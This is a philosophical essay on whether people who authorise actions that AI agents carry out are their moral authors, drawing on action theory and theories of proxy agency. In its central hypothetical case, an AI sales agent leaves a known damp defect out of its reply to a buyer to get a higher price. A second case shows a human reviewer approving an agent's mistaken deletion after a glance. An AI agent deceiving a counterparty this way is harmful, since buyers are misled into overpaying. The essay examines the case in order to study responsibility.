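# Does a Person Who Authorises an Action Remain Its Moral Author When a Machine Carries It Out?

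## The question, three cases and the vocabulary

To authorise an action is to give another party, or a system, the go-ahead to do it in one's name or on one's decision. An owner authorises a broker to sell a house, and a bank customer sets up a payment that a computer will make every month. Execution is carrying out what someone has authorised. When one party authorises and another executes, it becomes unclear whose act the result is. The moral author of an act is the person whose deed it is, and who therefore gets the credit or blame for it as their own doing. The principal is the party in whose name or on whose authority the act takes place. Usually one person is both, but not always, because rules such as company law, a software licence or the customs of a committee can make someone the principal whatever that person understood or intended. The question is whether someone who authorises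 an act that a machine executes is still its moral author, or only its principal.

There is a good case that a person who authorises an action remains its moral author, because they agreed voluntarily and the action would not have happened otherwise. But what follows may go beyond what they agreed to, or be quite unlike what they thought they were agreeing to. The entry *Moral Responsibility* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They certainly caused the explosion, but it is open to doubt whether they are morally responsible for it, or at least blameworthy. Someone who presses a button marked "approve" may be in the same position.

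The opposite answer, "no, the machine did it", reflects the fact that recent systems take steps that no person selected. But the same reasoning would imply that a person who fires a rifle did nothing, because the rifle propels the bullet. "Did it" may also mean only "caused it". Hieronymi (2019), in *Agency and Responsibility*, starts her list of everyday uses of "responsible" with extreme heat that was responsible for an engine failure, where the word simply means "cause". Anyone who argues that the machine replaces the person as moral author has to show that it does more than the heat did, or that its involvement breaks the person's own link with the act.

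The paperwork for a single product can support both answers. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation of AI coding tools with the contracts that govern their use. When GitHub's Copilot agent changes a piece of software, the stored record lists the agent as author of the change and the human who assigned the task as co-author. GitHub's terms for individual users, however, make the user responsible for reviewing, testing and validating the output. Neither document settles who the moral author is, because moral authorship cannot be removed from the human by a log entry or conferred by a contract clause. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines good delegation as including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, but a definition cannot settle the question either. Authority to act can plainly pass from one party to another, but whether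 responsibility leaves the person who passed it on is disputed.

### Three cases

In Case A, the trap, the owner of an empty house rigs a loaded gun to fire at intruders when the front door opens, then goes away. Weeks later someone opens the door and the gun shoots them. All the device can do is fire when the door opens, so it would also shoot a neighbour who had come to check on a leak. The owner knows this and is the only person who has decided anything.

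In case B, the flat sale, a seller hands the sale of a flat to an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking many steps without asking permission at each one. The seller tells it to get the best price and uploads papers that include an old survey mentioning damp behind a wall. When the buyer asks about the flat's condition, the agent sends a favourable reply that omits the damp, and the buyer pays too much. The seller gave no instruction about defects and did not read the messages. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) calls it a "delegation failure" when an agent departs from the conduct its user expected. The term fits case B only if the seller expected the agent to be candid, which the case does not specify.

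In Case C, the approval, an AI agent in a company proposes actions, and none goes ahead until a human reviewer clicks "approve". The reviewer looks for a few seconds at a proposal to delete a set of customer records, then clicks. The deletion is a mistake that a careful reading would have caught. Unlike the seller, the reviewer approved the specific act that did the harm. Farrag and Saber describe a real gate like this on GitHub, where automated workflows on an agent's code wait by default for a person with the right permissions to click a button. A user can get through it without reading anything. The stored approval is evidence that someone with authority gave approval, but it contains no information about what that person understood.

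### Causing, authoring, answering and paying

Calling someone responsible for a harm can mean that they caused it, that it was their deed, that they must answer for it, or that they must pay compensation for it. Many bad arguments about machines come from proving one of these claims and asserting another.

The philosopher Gary Watson drew the best-known distinction on this subject, between attributability and accountability, in his 1996 essay "Two Faces of Responsibility". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conduct is attributable to a person when it comes from their own values and so reveals something about what Watson called their "fundamental evaluative orientation". People hold one another accountable when they demand certain conduct and respond adversely if they don't get it. Because adverse treatment hurts, it raises questions of fairness. If a brutal upbringing made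 decency overwhelmingly difficult for a man, his cruel acts may still be attributable to him, but others have reason to moderate their blame. According to the notes on the essay in The Fourth Heaven's *Graduate 108* (2008), Watson's principle is that sanctions are unfair unless people had a reasonable opportunity to avoid them.

Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that two faces are too few. His later summary, *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins* (2018), ties each of three kinds of responsibility to a different thing that people react to in one another:

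- Attributability concerns character, meaning the person's lasting cares and commitments. Admiration and disdain are the typical responses.
- Answerability concerns judgement about reasons. The demand is always comparative: why did you do this instead of not doing it?
- Accountability concerns regard, that is, whether the person took others seriously. Its typical response is anger at a slight.

Shoemaker holds that a person can have the capacity for any of these while lacking another. On his account, psychopaths have characters and can weigh some reasons, so disdain and disapproval may be fitting responses to them, but they lack the empathy that would make anger fitting.

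Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. To be responsible for something is to be open in principle to a demand to justify it, and such a demand makes sense only for things that reflect one's judgements about reasons, which one's height, for example, does not. Shoemaker's counterexample is a mother who cannot stop caring about her son, a serial killer, though she judges him worthless. He thinks her care reveals something about her, but that asking her to justify it is pointless. Smith replies that the care does rest on reasons, found in their shared history, since a woman who gave the boy up at birth would presumably not feel it. She admits that she sees no way of rationally settling their disagreement over such examples. The terms are useful even while the dispute is unsettled,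 because one can ask whether an act expresses someone and whether they can be asked to justify it without deciding whether the answers ever differ.

Shoemaker's independence claim is about the capacities of different kinds of people, and the seller in case B presumably has all of them. The harder question is how a particular act is connected to a person who has all these capacities. Here, an act is attributable to a person when it expresses them; a person is answerable for it when others can ask them to justify it; and a person is liable for it when they must bear its costs or penalties. Attributability comes closest to moral authorship. Liability is narrower than Watson's or Shoemaker's accountability, which includes resentment and indignation. The narrower notion is useful because a person can owe money under a rule even when nobody has any reason to resent them. Other fields use these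 words differently. In Dubnick's work on accountability, which *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) reviews, "attributability" refers to holding workers to account for what they do outside work.

Suppose the seller in case B is honest and would have told the buyer about the damp if asked in person. She is a cause of the deception, because the agent would have sent nothing without her instruction. But the concealment does not express who she is, because it goes against her values.

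On Smith's test, the seller is answerable for what reflects her own judgements, and she never judged that hiding the damp was worth doing. She did judge that "get the best price" was a good enough instruction for a program that would be writing to strangers, and the buyer can fairly ask her why. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defend a stronger view, which they call strict moral answerability. They hold that the principal of an AI agent must answer for what goes wrong regardless of fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Both views lead back to the moment when she set the agent going, but Smith's requires her to justify the instruction, while strict answerability requires her to justify the concealment itself. An honest seller can give reasons for the instruction, but all she can do about the concealment is explain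 how it came about, apologise and put it right. She may have a duty to do that, and Baum and colleagues have a good case for it, but the duty is weak evidence that the concealment was her deed.

Who must pay compensation is a separate question. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes the ordinary rule that a human agent who carries out instructions for a disclosed principal binds that principal. It also reports that the scope of authority, or what the principal authorised, can be hard to determine when the agent is an AI system. If the rule covers case B, the honest seller must compensate the buyer for a deception that she neither wanted nor knew about. She is then a cause of the lie, answerable at least for her instruction, and liable to the buyer, but she is not the lie's author.

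In the second case, the seller knew about the damp and kept the instruction vague so that she would never have to hear how the agent dealt with it. The messages and the bill are the same as before, but the concealment now carries out something she wanted, and the buyer is angry with the right person. If the law in her country left buyers to look out for themselves, she could be the moral author and still owe nothing. In a third case, between these two, the seller knew about the damp and never thought about the buyer. She did not decide in favour of deceit, but she showed the poor regard that Shoemaker thinks anger responds to. A court could treat all three sellers alike, so a ruling on who pays is poor evidence about who acted.

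### Animator, author and principal

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) argued that the word "speaker" similarly conflates three roles. The animator produces the sounds, the author selects the sentiments and the words, and the principal is the person whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". In casual conversation one person fills all three roles, but institutions routinely divide them. In *Participation*, Goodwin (2004) gives the example of a press secretary who speaks words that a speechwriter composed on behalf of a head of state. The head of state is the principal despite having neither written nor spoken the words.

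The scheme need not be limited to talk, and Sidnell's *Reframing Footing* discusses a proposal by the anthropologist Paul Kockelman to extend it to all forms of human action. Even without that extension, it fits case B easily because the harmful act is a message. The AI agent composes and sends it, and the seller is the principal. *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship* (O'Driscoll and McGreal, 2026) assigns the roles in the same way for academic writing, where AI may shape much of the text while a human remains the principal. It renames Goffman's author the "designer", since in ordinary English the author of an article is also the person who stands behind it. The same ambiguity could cause confusion here. Goffman's author composes the words, whereas a moral author is the one whose deed the act is, so the fact that the AI agent wrote the message does not settle who its moral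 author is.

Goffman's division shows that a principal need not have composed what goes out in their name, but not that a principal is always a moral author. His own description gives a reason to doubt that. He says that to speak of a principal is to deal "not so much with a body or mind" as with a person active in some social role, and a role can commit someone to a statement they know nothing about. If the press secretary tells a lie while the head of state is asleep, the head of state is committed to the statement and will have to defend or withdraw it in the morning. Whether the head of state lied depends on what they knew and wanted, which their role does not determine.

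O'Driscoll and McGreal offer two grounds for treating the human writer as principal. The writer decides which AI-generated material to keep, change and endorse, and the writer affirms responsibility by submitting the work. A conscientious scholar does both, but the reviewer in case C has done the equivalent of submitting while making hardly any of the decisions.

### Three questions in one

The original question therefore has parts that could have different answers. The first is whether authorisation transmits authorship, so that an act done on someone's authority becomes that person's act. Philosophers discuss this as proxy agency, and it arises without machines, as when a human broker or lawyer acts for a client. Case B adds a difficulty, because the seller authorised a sale at the best price and the agent achieved this by a means she never mentioned.

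A second question is whether automation interrupts authorship. In case A, there is no other decision-maker whose deed would have to pass to the owner. If the shooting is the owner's deed, that is because his own action reaches the victim through the device, as it would through a rifle in his hands. This explanation doesn't depend on any transfer, so someone who rejects transmission could still accept it. We need to examine whether it still holds when a device selects its own means, as the agent in case B does and the gun does not.

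The remaining question is how much the authoriser must understand and decide. In case C the reviewer approved the very act that the system carried out, but a few seconds' glance falls far short of full agency, which means acting with understanding, for one's own reasons and with a real ability to decide otherwise. Requiring all of that for authorship seems too strict. People sign mortgages they have only half read, and the mortgages are still theirs. The requirement would also let a reviewer escape authorship by declining to read. But if a click were enough by itself, someone tricked about what the button did would be the author of whatever it set off.

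## How far a person's own action reaches through a machine

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) imagines a man pumping water into a house's drinking-water tank. Someone has poisoned the source and told him so. The people in the house run a great state and are exterminating the Jews, and the poisoner expects better men to take power once these rulers are dead. The man at the pump is moving his arm, pumping water, filling the tank and poisoning the household. He is also contracting muscles he could not name and making the pump click in a noticeable rhythm. Anscombe argues that these are all descriptions of a single action.

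An action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Anscombe's test is to ask the person "Why are you doing that?" and see whether he gives a reason. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay on the book, applies the test to a man pumping poisoned water. When asked why he is poisoning those people, he says that he wants better men in power, so the poisoning is intentional. When asked why he is tapping out a rhythm, he says he didn't realise he was, so the tapping isn't. Someone may also know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's, but sawing Smith's plank is not a second action. Asking "Why?" repeatedly shows how the descriptions are ordered. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, the man moves his arm because he is pumping, and pumps because he is replenishing the water supply.

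In "Agency" (1971), reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson proposed that an event is a person's action if what the person did was intentional under at least one description. If I tip out my cup thinking it holds tea, and it holds coffee, then spilling the coffee is my action, because I meant to empty the cup. If the coffee spills because you jog my hand, spilling it isn't my action. In another example, a naval officer presses a button to call a steward to bring tea, but the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. Davidson says that the officer sank the *Bismarck*, though the sinking would not have been his action if a wave had thrown him against the button.

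Davidson accepts that someone mistaken about what a button does is still the agent of whatever it sets off. Being an agent in his sense, however, requires much less than being a moral author. The officer did sink the ship, but he would hardly deserve credit for it.

### The accordion

Suppose a man flicks a switch, which lights a room, which alerts a prowler outside. We can say that he flicked the switch, that he lit the room or that he alerted the prowler. Joel Feinberg called this the "accordion effect", because a description of what someone did can stretch to include its results or shrink to leave them out. Davidson adds that only the description stretches. When the queen pours poison into the king's ear, it would be absurd to think she still has to kill him after her hand has moved. To kill someone is to do something that causes their death, and she has done it. This is the point of his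 most quoted sentence, "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." In 1979 he added a note calling it misleading out of context. He accepted that people build dams and murder one another, but denied that they do so by performing some further act on top of moving their bodies.

If everything after a person's last bodily movement is up to nature, it makes no difference whether the rest involves a lever, a timer or a program that runs through ten thousand steps. In case A, the owner rigged the gun to shoot whoever came through the door, and it did, so his rigging of the gun was an act of shooting the intruder, although he was miles away at the time. The shooting is still his act if the visitor turns out to be his neighbour. Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras, who is Polonius, without intentionally killing Polonius. In the same way, the owner's single act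 is both an intentional shooting of the person at the door and an unintentional shooting of his neighbour.

If rigging the gun and shooting the intruder are the same event, the owner shot the intruder weeks before the bullet hit anyone, which seems odd. Davidson worried about this kind of puzzle for years and eventually abandoned his first solution to it. Perhaps only the wording is odd. A letter that offends its reader on Friday was already offensive when its author wrote it on Monday, though nobody could have said then that it had offended anyone.

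Other critics deny that there is only one act. *Act individuation and basic acts* presents the philosopher Alvin Goldman's objection that John's pulling the trigger caused the gun to go off but his killing Smith did not, so the two cannot be the same act. *Action and Crime* (1994) makes the same kind of argument using an act that sends Dolly to sleep and wakes Molly in another room. This is a serious objection to Davidson's way of counting, but it makes little difference here, because on the rival count the owner performed both acts, the rigging and the shooting.

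McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, objects to Davidson's drawing the line between action and nature at the skin. A paralysed patient who tries to move an arm and fails is stopped by nature just as much as someone who can't lift a heavy weight. By Davidson's reasoning, perhaps all we ever do is try. But if a muscle is as much a part of nature as a gun is, there is even less reason to think that using a gun means the act is no longer the person's own.

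A passage on Leiter Reports (2011), a philosophy blog, raises more problems for the claim that all machines are alike. It describes a view on which a hammer's movement is part of a single structured activity that extends beyond the body, as the movement of the skis is in skiing, rather than an effect of moving one's arm. A lever in someone's hand could likewise be part of what they are doing. The gun in case A could not, because it fires while the owner is doing something else entirely, so the shot is at most an effect of what he did. But the queen's poison also works after she has finished with it, and we say without hesitation that she killed the king. Davidson's account seems better for harm that occurs after the person has acted.

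### When the program picks the means

Davidson noticed an exception to the accordion effect. In a footnote, he describes a case in which Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford, and Smith does so intentionally. We certainly won't say that Jones shot Clifford, and we may or may not say that Jones killed him. Criminal law has a related rule that a free human act breaks the chain of causation. For case B, we therefore need to know whether the AI agent is more like Smith or the poison.

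Wong notes in *Interrogating artificial agency* that philosophers usually ask which behaviour counts as action and assume that the thing behaving can act at all. For artificial systems, that has to be shown. Judging a system by its internal organisation risks prejudice in favour of whatever is built like us, while judging it by its behaviour risks seeing agents everywhere, since people have attributed agency even to moving geometric shapes. Some standards are also very low. Wong cites the philosopher Tyler Burge, who counts certain single-celled organisms as agents. An AI agent might well qualify by that standard, but the buyer's loss could still be the seller's doing. A man who puts bacteria in a well has poisoned the village, even if bacteria are agents in Burge's sense. The accordion stops at Smith because he understood that he was shooting a man and could have refused for reasons of his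 own. Unless the same is true of the AI agent, the accordion stretches from the seller's instruction to the buyer's loss.

The table below gives five descriptions of what the seller did. She intends a result if it is her aim or a means to her aim, and foresees it if she expects it without intending it. A result is foreseeable if she doesn't expect it but would have if she had given it reasonable thought. The honest seller would have told the buyer about the damp if asked, and the evasive seller kept her instruction vague on purpose.

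| What the seller did | Honest seller | Evasive seller |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to sell at the best price | Intended | Intended |
| Let it send messages that she would not read | Foreseen | Intended |
| Had the flat presented in a good light | Foreseen | Intended |
| Left the damp out of the reply to the buyer | Foreseeable | Intended |
| Deceived the buyer | Foreseeable | Intended |

The omission was foreseeable because price was the only goal in the instruction, and the papers included a survey that would lower it. If the agent had instead forged a second survey saying the wall was sound, the honest seller might fairly say that they neither foresaw the forgery nor could have foreseen it, at least if such programs had no record of forgery.

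On Davidson's test, all five descriptions can be true of the honest seller, who deceived the buyer in the same way that the officer sank the *Bismarck*. She can have done this without being the author of a lie, because nobody lies by accident. Some people use "deceive" for any act that leaves someone with a false belief, and others use it only for acts that aim to do so, so two people who disagree about whether she deceived the buyer may agree about everything that happened.

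Even if the evasive seller had no idea what the agent wrote, she may still have acted intentionally. Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing. Davidson gives the counterexample of a man trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes. He doesn't know whether he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making them intentionally. Schwenkler, in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, is generally sympathetic to Anscombe but agrees that a person can do something intentionally without knowing that she is doing it. The evasive seller is in the carbon copier's position, except that she has arranged not to look. Describing her action more mildly wouldn't excuse her either. God and the Good Life gives the example of calling the killing of innocent people "collateral damage", which Anscombe would not have accepted as an excuse.

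### The right result by the wrong route

A person's action can cause exactly the result they wanted without their having brought it about intentionally. Davidson takes an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. David Armstrong proposed that a result is intentional only if it comes about roughly as the person had reasoned it would, in this case through a bullet wound. Davidson was not sure that this would work, and he thought a related problem insoluble. In that problem, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that he could loosen his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he never chose to let go.

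The flat sale differs from the case of the pigs, although the seller also got what she wanted, a high price, by a means she had not considered. She used the agent because it would find a means, and if the buyer had cared nothing about damp, it would have tried something else. The gunman's plan did not involve the pigs, and they would not have tried another way to bring about the result he wanted. Case B would resemble the stampede more closely if all the agent's messages had landed in a spam folder and the buyer had overpaid after confusing the flat with the larger one upstairs.

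So a route is not deviant merely because a machine chose it, but it may still be outside the person's plan. The honest seller was counting on the agent to find an honest way to get the price she wanted, even if she never said so. The agent got that price by concealment, which her own reasoning excluded.

Even a plan without such limits covers what happens only under a general description. Someone who intends to get the best price by whatever means the agent finds does not, by that alone, intend to get it by hiding damp. The evasive seller did intend to hide it, because she hoped the damp would go unmentioned.

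A person can still be the agent of a result that her action caused by a deviant route. On Davidson's test, the man whose shot stampeded the pigs is the agent of the death because he fired intentionally, though he may not have killed the victim intentionally. Likewise, a seller who could prove that the machine's route was deviant could answer the charge that she meant the result to happen, but not the charge that she brought it about.

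### Could the program be part of the seller?

Some philosophers would count certain devices as parts of the people who use them. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, discuss "AI-extenders", which carry out part of their user's thinking. One example is a taxi driver who has learned to navigate a city entirely through an app. Her skill is negligible without the app, so it makes sense to study the two as a unit. The paper uses A[E] for a person A extended by a device E, and A+E for two agents acting together. The driver does not collaborate with her app, because it is not autonomous and so is not a second agent. If the seller and her program were an A[E], the reply to the buyer would be the seller's own work.

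This definition only covers devices that are not autonomous. The program in case B writes to strangers while the seller is out, which puts it closer to the delivery robot that Telakivi and colleagues mention as a contrast. Selecting means does not by itself make a device more than an extension, though selecting ends might. The navigation app selects the route and is still a clear example of an extender. But the app's choices take effect only through the driver, who makes every turn herself and can ignore a bad one, whereas the program's messages reach the buyer without passing through the seller.

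The objection is stronger when it comes to ends. Telakivi and colleagues imagine Reko, a busy father who gets a digital assistant to plan his days. It schedules his tasks, suggests replies to his friends and sometimes advises him to drop a commitment altogether, until his choices come from the device rather than from him. They think it more natural to say that the technology is suppressing Reko as a moral agent than that it has extended him. They are more willing to count a device as part of the agent when it supplies a capacity needed for moral agency, as with a shirt that helps a woman with a severe personality disorder to control her impulses. The seller in case B already had the capacities that moral agency requires, and used a machine because she preferred not to sell her flat herself.

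Counting the program as part of her would also wrongly make its choice to omit the damp her own. The honest seller would then be a liar, even though she had decided nothing about the damp.

### What people still know about what they are doing

Delegating a task changes which descriptions of it a person can give. In *AI, proofing, and the meaning of what we do*, Herzog (2025) starts from Anscombe's pump example and asks which parts of an action could be outsourced to people who don't know its other descriptions. Her own example is correcting the proofs of an academic paper. She used to think of this as giving the text a last polish, but the publisher's new online system interrupted her with so many queries, some apparently AI-generated, that she ended up struggling with bibliography fields.

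She connects this with a psychological theory from the 1980s that people prefer to describe their actions in high-level terms and fall back on low-level ones when something goes wrong. In one experiment, people drinking coffee from an unwieldy half-kilo cup described their action in lower-level terms than people with ordinary cups. Herzog looked for replications and found neither successful nor failed ones, so the theory offers only weak support.

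Her worry about workers who are left with only the low-level descriptions fits the reviewer in case C fairly well. He knows that he is clicking "approve" and clearing an item from a queue, and he may even know that the item is a deletion. But he doesn't know that he is destroying records the company needs. The seller in case B has the reverse problem. She knows that she is selling her flat, but not that she is keeping information about the wall from this buyer. Since the program never interrupts her, she has no occasion to think about the details of the sale, where the wrong was done.

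Both sellers could truthfully say "I was not aware I was doing that", in which case Anscombe's question no longer applies, but this may not excuse them. We can use the theory of action to determine that a deed was theirs under one description and intentional under another, but not how much blame they deserve. The same five descriptions are true of the honest seller and the one who never thought about the buyer, and the same ones are intended, foreseen or merely foreseeable. Yet the buyer has more reason to be angry with the seller who never thought about them.

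## Theories of authorisation: when another's act counts as yours

When Smith shot Clifford at Jones's prompting, the shooting was Smith's act and not Jones's. But if Jones's lawyer files his bankruptcy papers, Jones has filed for bankruptcy, even though the lawyer chose as freely as Smith did. Causation alone can't explain the difference, since Jones got someone else to act in both cases. The lawyer, unlike Smith, had the kind of authority from Jones that courts and creditors recognise.

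In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes takes his vocabulary for authorisation from the theatre. He notes that *persona* was the Latin for an actor's mask, and he calls anyone who speaks or acts for another person an actor. The author is the person who "owns" the actor's words and deeds, much as people own goods. Just as an owner has a right to possess a thing, an author has a right to do an act, and Hobbes calls that right authority. An actor acts by authority when the person who has the right licenses him to use it.

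For Hobbes, a contract that an actor makes by authority binds the author as if he had made it himself, but only within the limits of the authority he gave. Anyone who deals with an actor without knowing those limits does so at his own risk. If the actor has invented his authority, the contract binds only him, since there is "no author but himself". Hobbes applies the same idea to wrongdoing. If an author commands something against the law of nature, by which Hobbes means the moral rules that reason discovers, and the actor has already covenanted to obey, the author breaks that law and the actor does not. The whole wrong can therefore pass to the author, though few people would now say this of a soldier who shoots prisoners on command.

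He also says that a church, a hospital or a bridge can't be an author, so the rector, master or overseer who acts for it must get his authority from the people who own or govern it. Children and people without the use of reason can't authorise their guardians either, though they may become authors of what a guardian did if they later judge it reasonable.

In these examples a person represents a thing. Hobbes does not consider the reverse, as in case B, where a thing represents a person, and his rules fit it badly. Under those rules, a human actor who goes beyond his commission bears the obligation himself, but when a program does so, there is no one in the actor's place to bear it.

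An author in Hobbes's sense is also probably not always a moral author. He counts sureties as conditional authors because they undertake to do something if another person fails to do it. Someone who guarantees a friend's debt may have to pay it, but the friend's default is not the guarantor's act.

### Roles that people accept

Hobbes takes it for granted that a licence can turn one person's act into another's. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, tries to explain how. He starts from the philosopher John Searle's idea of a status function, a function that something can perform only because people collectively accept it as having that function. A twenty-dollar bill, for example, buys things only because people treat it as money. Similarly, the rules of chess specify how a rook moves but not which object is the rook, so the players have to settle on one, and a bottle top will do if both of them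 treat it as the rook.

A status role is a status function that belongs to an agent, who fulfils it by making decisions. Some roles don't need the holder's consent. A prisoner of war, for example, has that status whether he accepts it or not. Ludwig builds his account of proxies on roles that their holders do accept, such as judge, professor and spokesperson.

Suppose a woman gives a friend power of attorney to complete the sale of her house. She accepts that the friend's signature will commit her, and the friend, the buyer and the legal system all accept the arrangement. When the friend signs the papers, it is the woman who sells the house. In Ludwig's terms she is a "constitutive" agent of the sale as well as a cause of it, because her authorisation is part of what makes the signature a sale. Not every verb allows this, since you haven't buttered your bread if you had someone else butter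 it.

Proxies often have much freedom. If a client lets a manager invest her savings as he thinks best, she counts as buying and selling shares. She intentionally handles her investments through him, but she does not intentionally buy the particular shares he picks. Here authorisation makes the act hers under a general description and leaves the details with the proxy. Davidson's theory implied something similar about the seller who wanted the best price by whatever means.

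Ludwig also distinguishes being someone's proxy from acting in their name. A court-appointed guardian who manages a child's property acts in the child's name, but we would not say that the child is buying and selling assets, because the child did not authorise anyone. An employee would be in a similar position if her company assigned her an AI agent without asking her and it sent messages in her name.

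Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* applies the theory to speech, which is relevant to case B because the harm there came from a message. If President Nixon's spokesman passed on a denial that both men believed to be false, Ludwig would hold Nixon, not the spokesman, responsible for the lie, since the spokesman's job is only to represent Nixon as making the denial. This view is lenient towards the spokesman, who could have refused to help.

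A principal can disavow anything a spokesperson says beyond her brief, and any detail more specific than the principal had in mind. In 2017 Sean Spicer, President Trump's press secretary, said that even Hitler had not sunk to using chemical weapons, and nobody took the administration to be committed to that view. A principal can also endorse such a remark afterwards. If he knows about it and could have objected, people may take his silence as endorsement. Ludwig observes that a vague brief can be useful to principals because it lets them edit the record. The evasive seller used her vague instruction this way.

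### One action in two events

Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, builds on Ludwig's theory to work out who is responsible when something goes wrong. He holds that a proxy action consists of two events, the authorisation and the execution. If a landlord sells a house through an estate agent, the landlord instructing the agent is one event and the agent concluding the sale is the other. The two may act for different reasons, the landlord to get the money and the agent to do what he agreed to do.

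The landlord transfers a power to the agent by authorising him. This is more than permission, which only removes an objection to doing something. The agent can now change who owns the house, which he could not do before. Because the power comes from the landlord, it can't exceed what the landlord had, so someone who doesn't own a house can't authorise anybody to sell it.

If the proxy stays within the scope of this authority, the principal is the author of the result and owes compensation for any damage. Otherwise, the proxy is the author and owes the compensation. When a spokesperson announces, as instructed, that her company's products have certain safeguards, the announcement is the company's. If she follows her instructions carelessly, the announcement is hers, although the company may still be liable for failing to supervise her. In an intermediate case, the company authorises an announcement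 without choosing the words, and the spokesperson uses derogatory language. Garcia-Godinez thinks the company is then the author of the announcement under a general description, but perhaps not of its specific content.

He treats blame separately. Since both parties contributed intentionally to the action, both are to blame if it is wrong, unless they have an excuse such as ignorance that was not their fault. In his example, which is close to case B, a seller and an estate agent sell a property that both know, or ought to know, is defective. Each is to blame for the whole sale, just as each member of a gang that kills someone is to blame for the killing.

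In this scheme, authorship determines who is liable for an act, and participation determines who is to blame. So when Garcia-Godinez concludes that a principal is the author of what a proxy does, he has shown that the principal is liable for the act, but not whether the act was the principal's own.

Garcia-Godinez contrasts authorship with ownership. If a dog bites someone, its owner may have to pay, but the dog was not the owner's proxy, because nobody can authorise a dog to do anything. An employer may likewise have to pay for an employee's negligence. He says that the negligent conduct belongs entirely to the employee and that the employer owns only its consequences. Presumably the same employee could be the company's proxy when she signs a contract it has empowered her to sign, but not when she negligently reverses a van into a wall.

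Garcia-Godinez argues, surprisingly, that nobody can authorise a crime. If I order Brian to kill Scott and he does, then on this view saying that I killed Scott by proxy is only loose talk. A power to act has to come from moral or legal rules, and since those rules give nobody a power to murder, nobody has one to transfer. Garcia-Godinez accepts that a mafia boss can give orders to a hitman, but he calls this delegation, meaning that the boss assigns a task within a chain of command or under coercion. He compares it with a board game in which one player authorises another to buy a country, though neither has any claim to the country once the game is over.

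That may be right about legal powers, but it is a poor guide to whose deed a killing is. The boss gave the go-ahead, which is all that authorisation means here, and most people would regard the murder as at least as much his as the hitman's. The restriction also has an odd result for fraud. The landlord with the defective house had a right to sell it, so he could authorise the sale, even though something was wrong with how it was done. But nobody has a right to defraud a buyer, so under the restriction a fraudulent message always falls outside the proxy's authority, even if the principal privately hoped for one.

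### Whose purpose the act serves

In *Authority, Cooperation, and Accountability* (2022), the philosopher Saba Bazargan-Forward proposed a theory that applies easily to crimes. Blomberg's *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability* (2024) explains the theory and argues against part of it. In the main example, an Olympic contender hires a goon to maim her rival, and the goon promises to do it and carries it out.

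A person acting alone decides what to do and then does it. Bazargan-Forward thinks that an agreement can divide these two jobs between a deliberator and an executor. When the goon promises the contender that he will maim her rival, he acquires a protected reason, which is a reason to maim the rival together with a reason to disregard most of the considerations against it. He has left the deliberating to the contender, so her reason for wanting the rival maimed becomes the purpose of what he does. If the rival asks why this happened to her, the answer lies in the contender's reason. The contender is accountable for the fact that the assault had this purpose. She is also accountable for the assault itself, but only because she helped to cause it.

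Bazargan-Forward holds that the agreement makes the contender accountable for the purpose of the assault, even without any causal influence. She would still be accountable for it if the goon forgot his promise and maimed the rival over something else. Suppose that after hiring the goon, the contender learns that someone will try to kill the rival if the rival competes, and that the rival is ignoring the threat. The contender now wants the rival out of the competition to save the rival's life. According to Bazargan-Forward, the purpose of the assault changes at that moment, even if the contender cannot reach the goon.

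Blomberg accepts that people divide deliberation and execution in this way, but he thinks the division works through ordinary causation. Suppose the goon maims a stranger for insulting him in the street, not knowing that she is the woman he was hired to attack. What the contender wanted does not explain why he attacked her. Blomberg makes the same point about a single person. Someone decides to go to the gym next week to sleep better, forgets about it, and then goes because a poster has made him want a six-pack. He is doing what he decided to do, but he is not exercising in order to sleep better.

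Blomberg also denies that a purpose can change from a distance. A man throws a stone at his neighbour's window out of spite and, while the stone is in the air, sees that the kitchen is on fire. He can't turn the throw into a warning by wishing it were one. If a purpose could change without any causal contact, it is hard to see why the contender couldn't improve hers between the assault and the trial.

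Blomberg is less sure about cases with many contributors. Suppose hundreds of criminals give small sums towards hiring an assassin, and the fund would have been large enough without any one donation. Bazargan-Forward can still hold each donor accountable for a wrongful purpose. Blomberg thinks we also want to hold each donor accountable, to some extent, for the hiring itself, and he suggests that a more sophisticated causal theory or a theory of group responsibility might explain why.

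For a single authoriser, though, Blomberg's arguments are convincing, and one of his examples involves a machine. A man telephones a friend early in the morning so that she doesn't miss a train. Her phone buzzes, and the purpose of the buzzing is to wake her up. The phone has made no promise and has no reasons, protected or otherwise. The buzzing has its purpose because the caller caused it with that aim. If Blomberg is right, what a device does to a victim can have the authoriser's wrongful purpose, just as what a goon does can.

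### When the executor cannot accept a role

Ludwig and Garcia-Godinez both require proxies to be agents who accept their role. For Garcia-Godinez, accepting means deliberately taking on the risk of being blamed and having to pay compensation, so it is not enough for an AI agent to produce the words "I accept". A program with no property can't pay anyone, and it is unclear what blaming it would achieve. If a future system met these conditions, it could be a proxy in the same sense as a broker.

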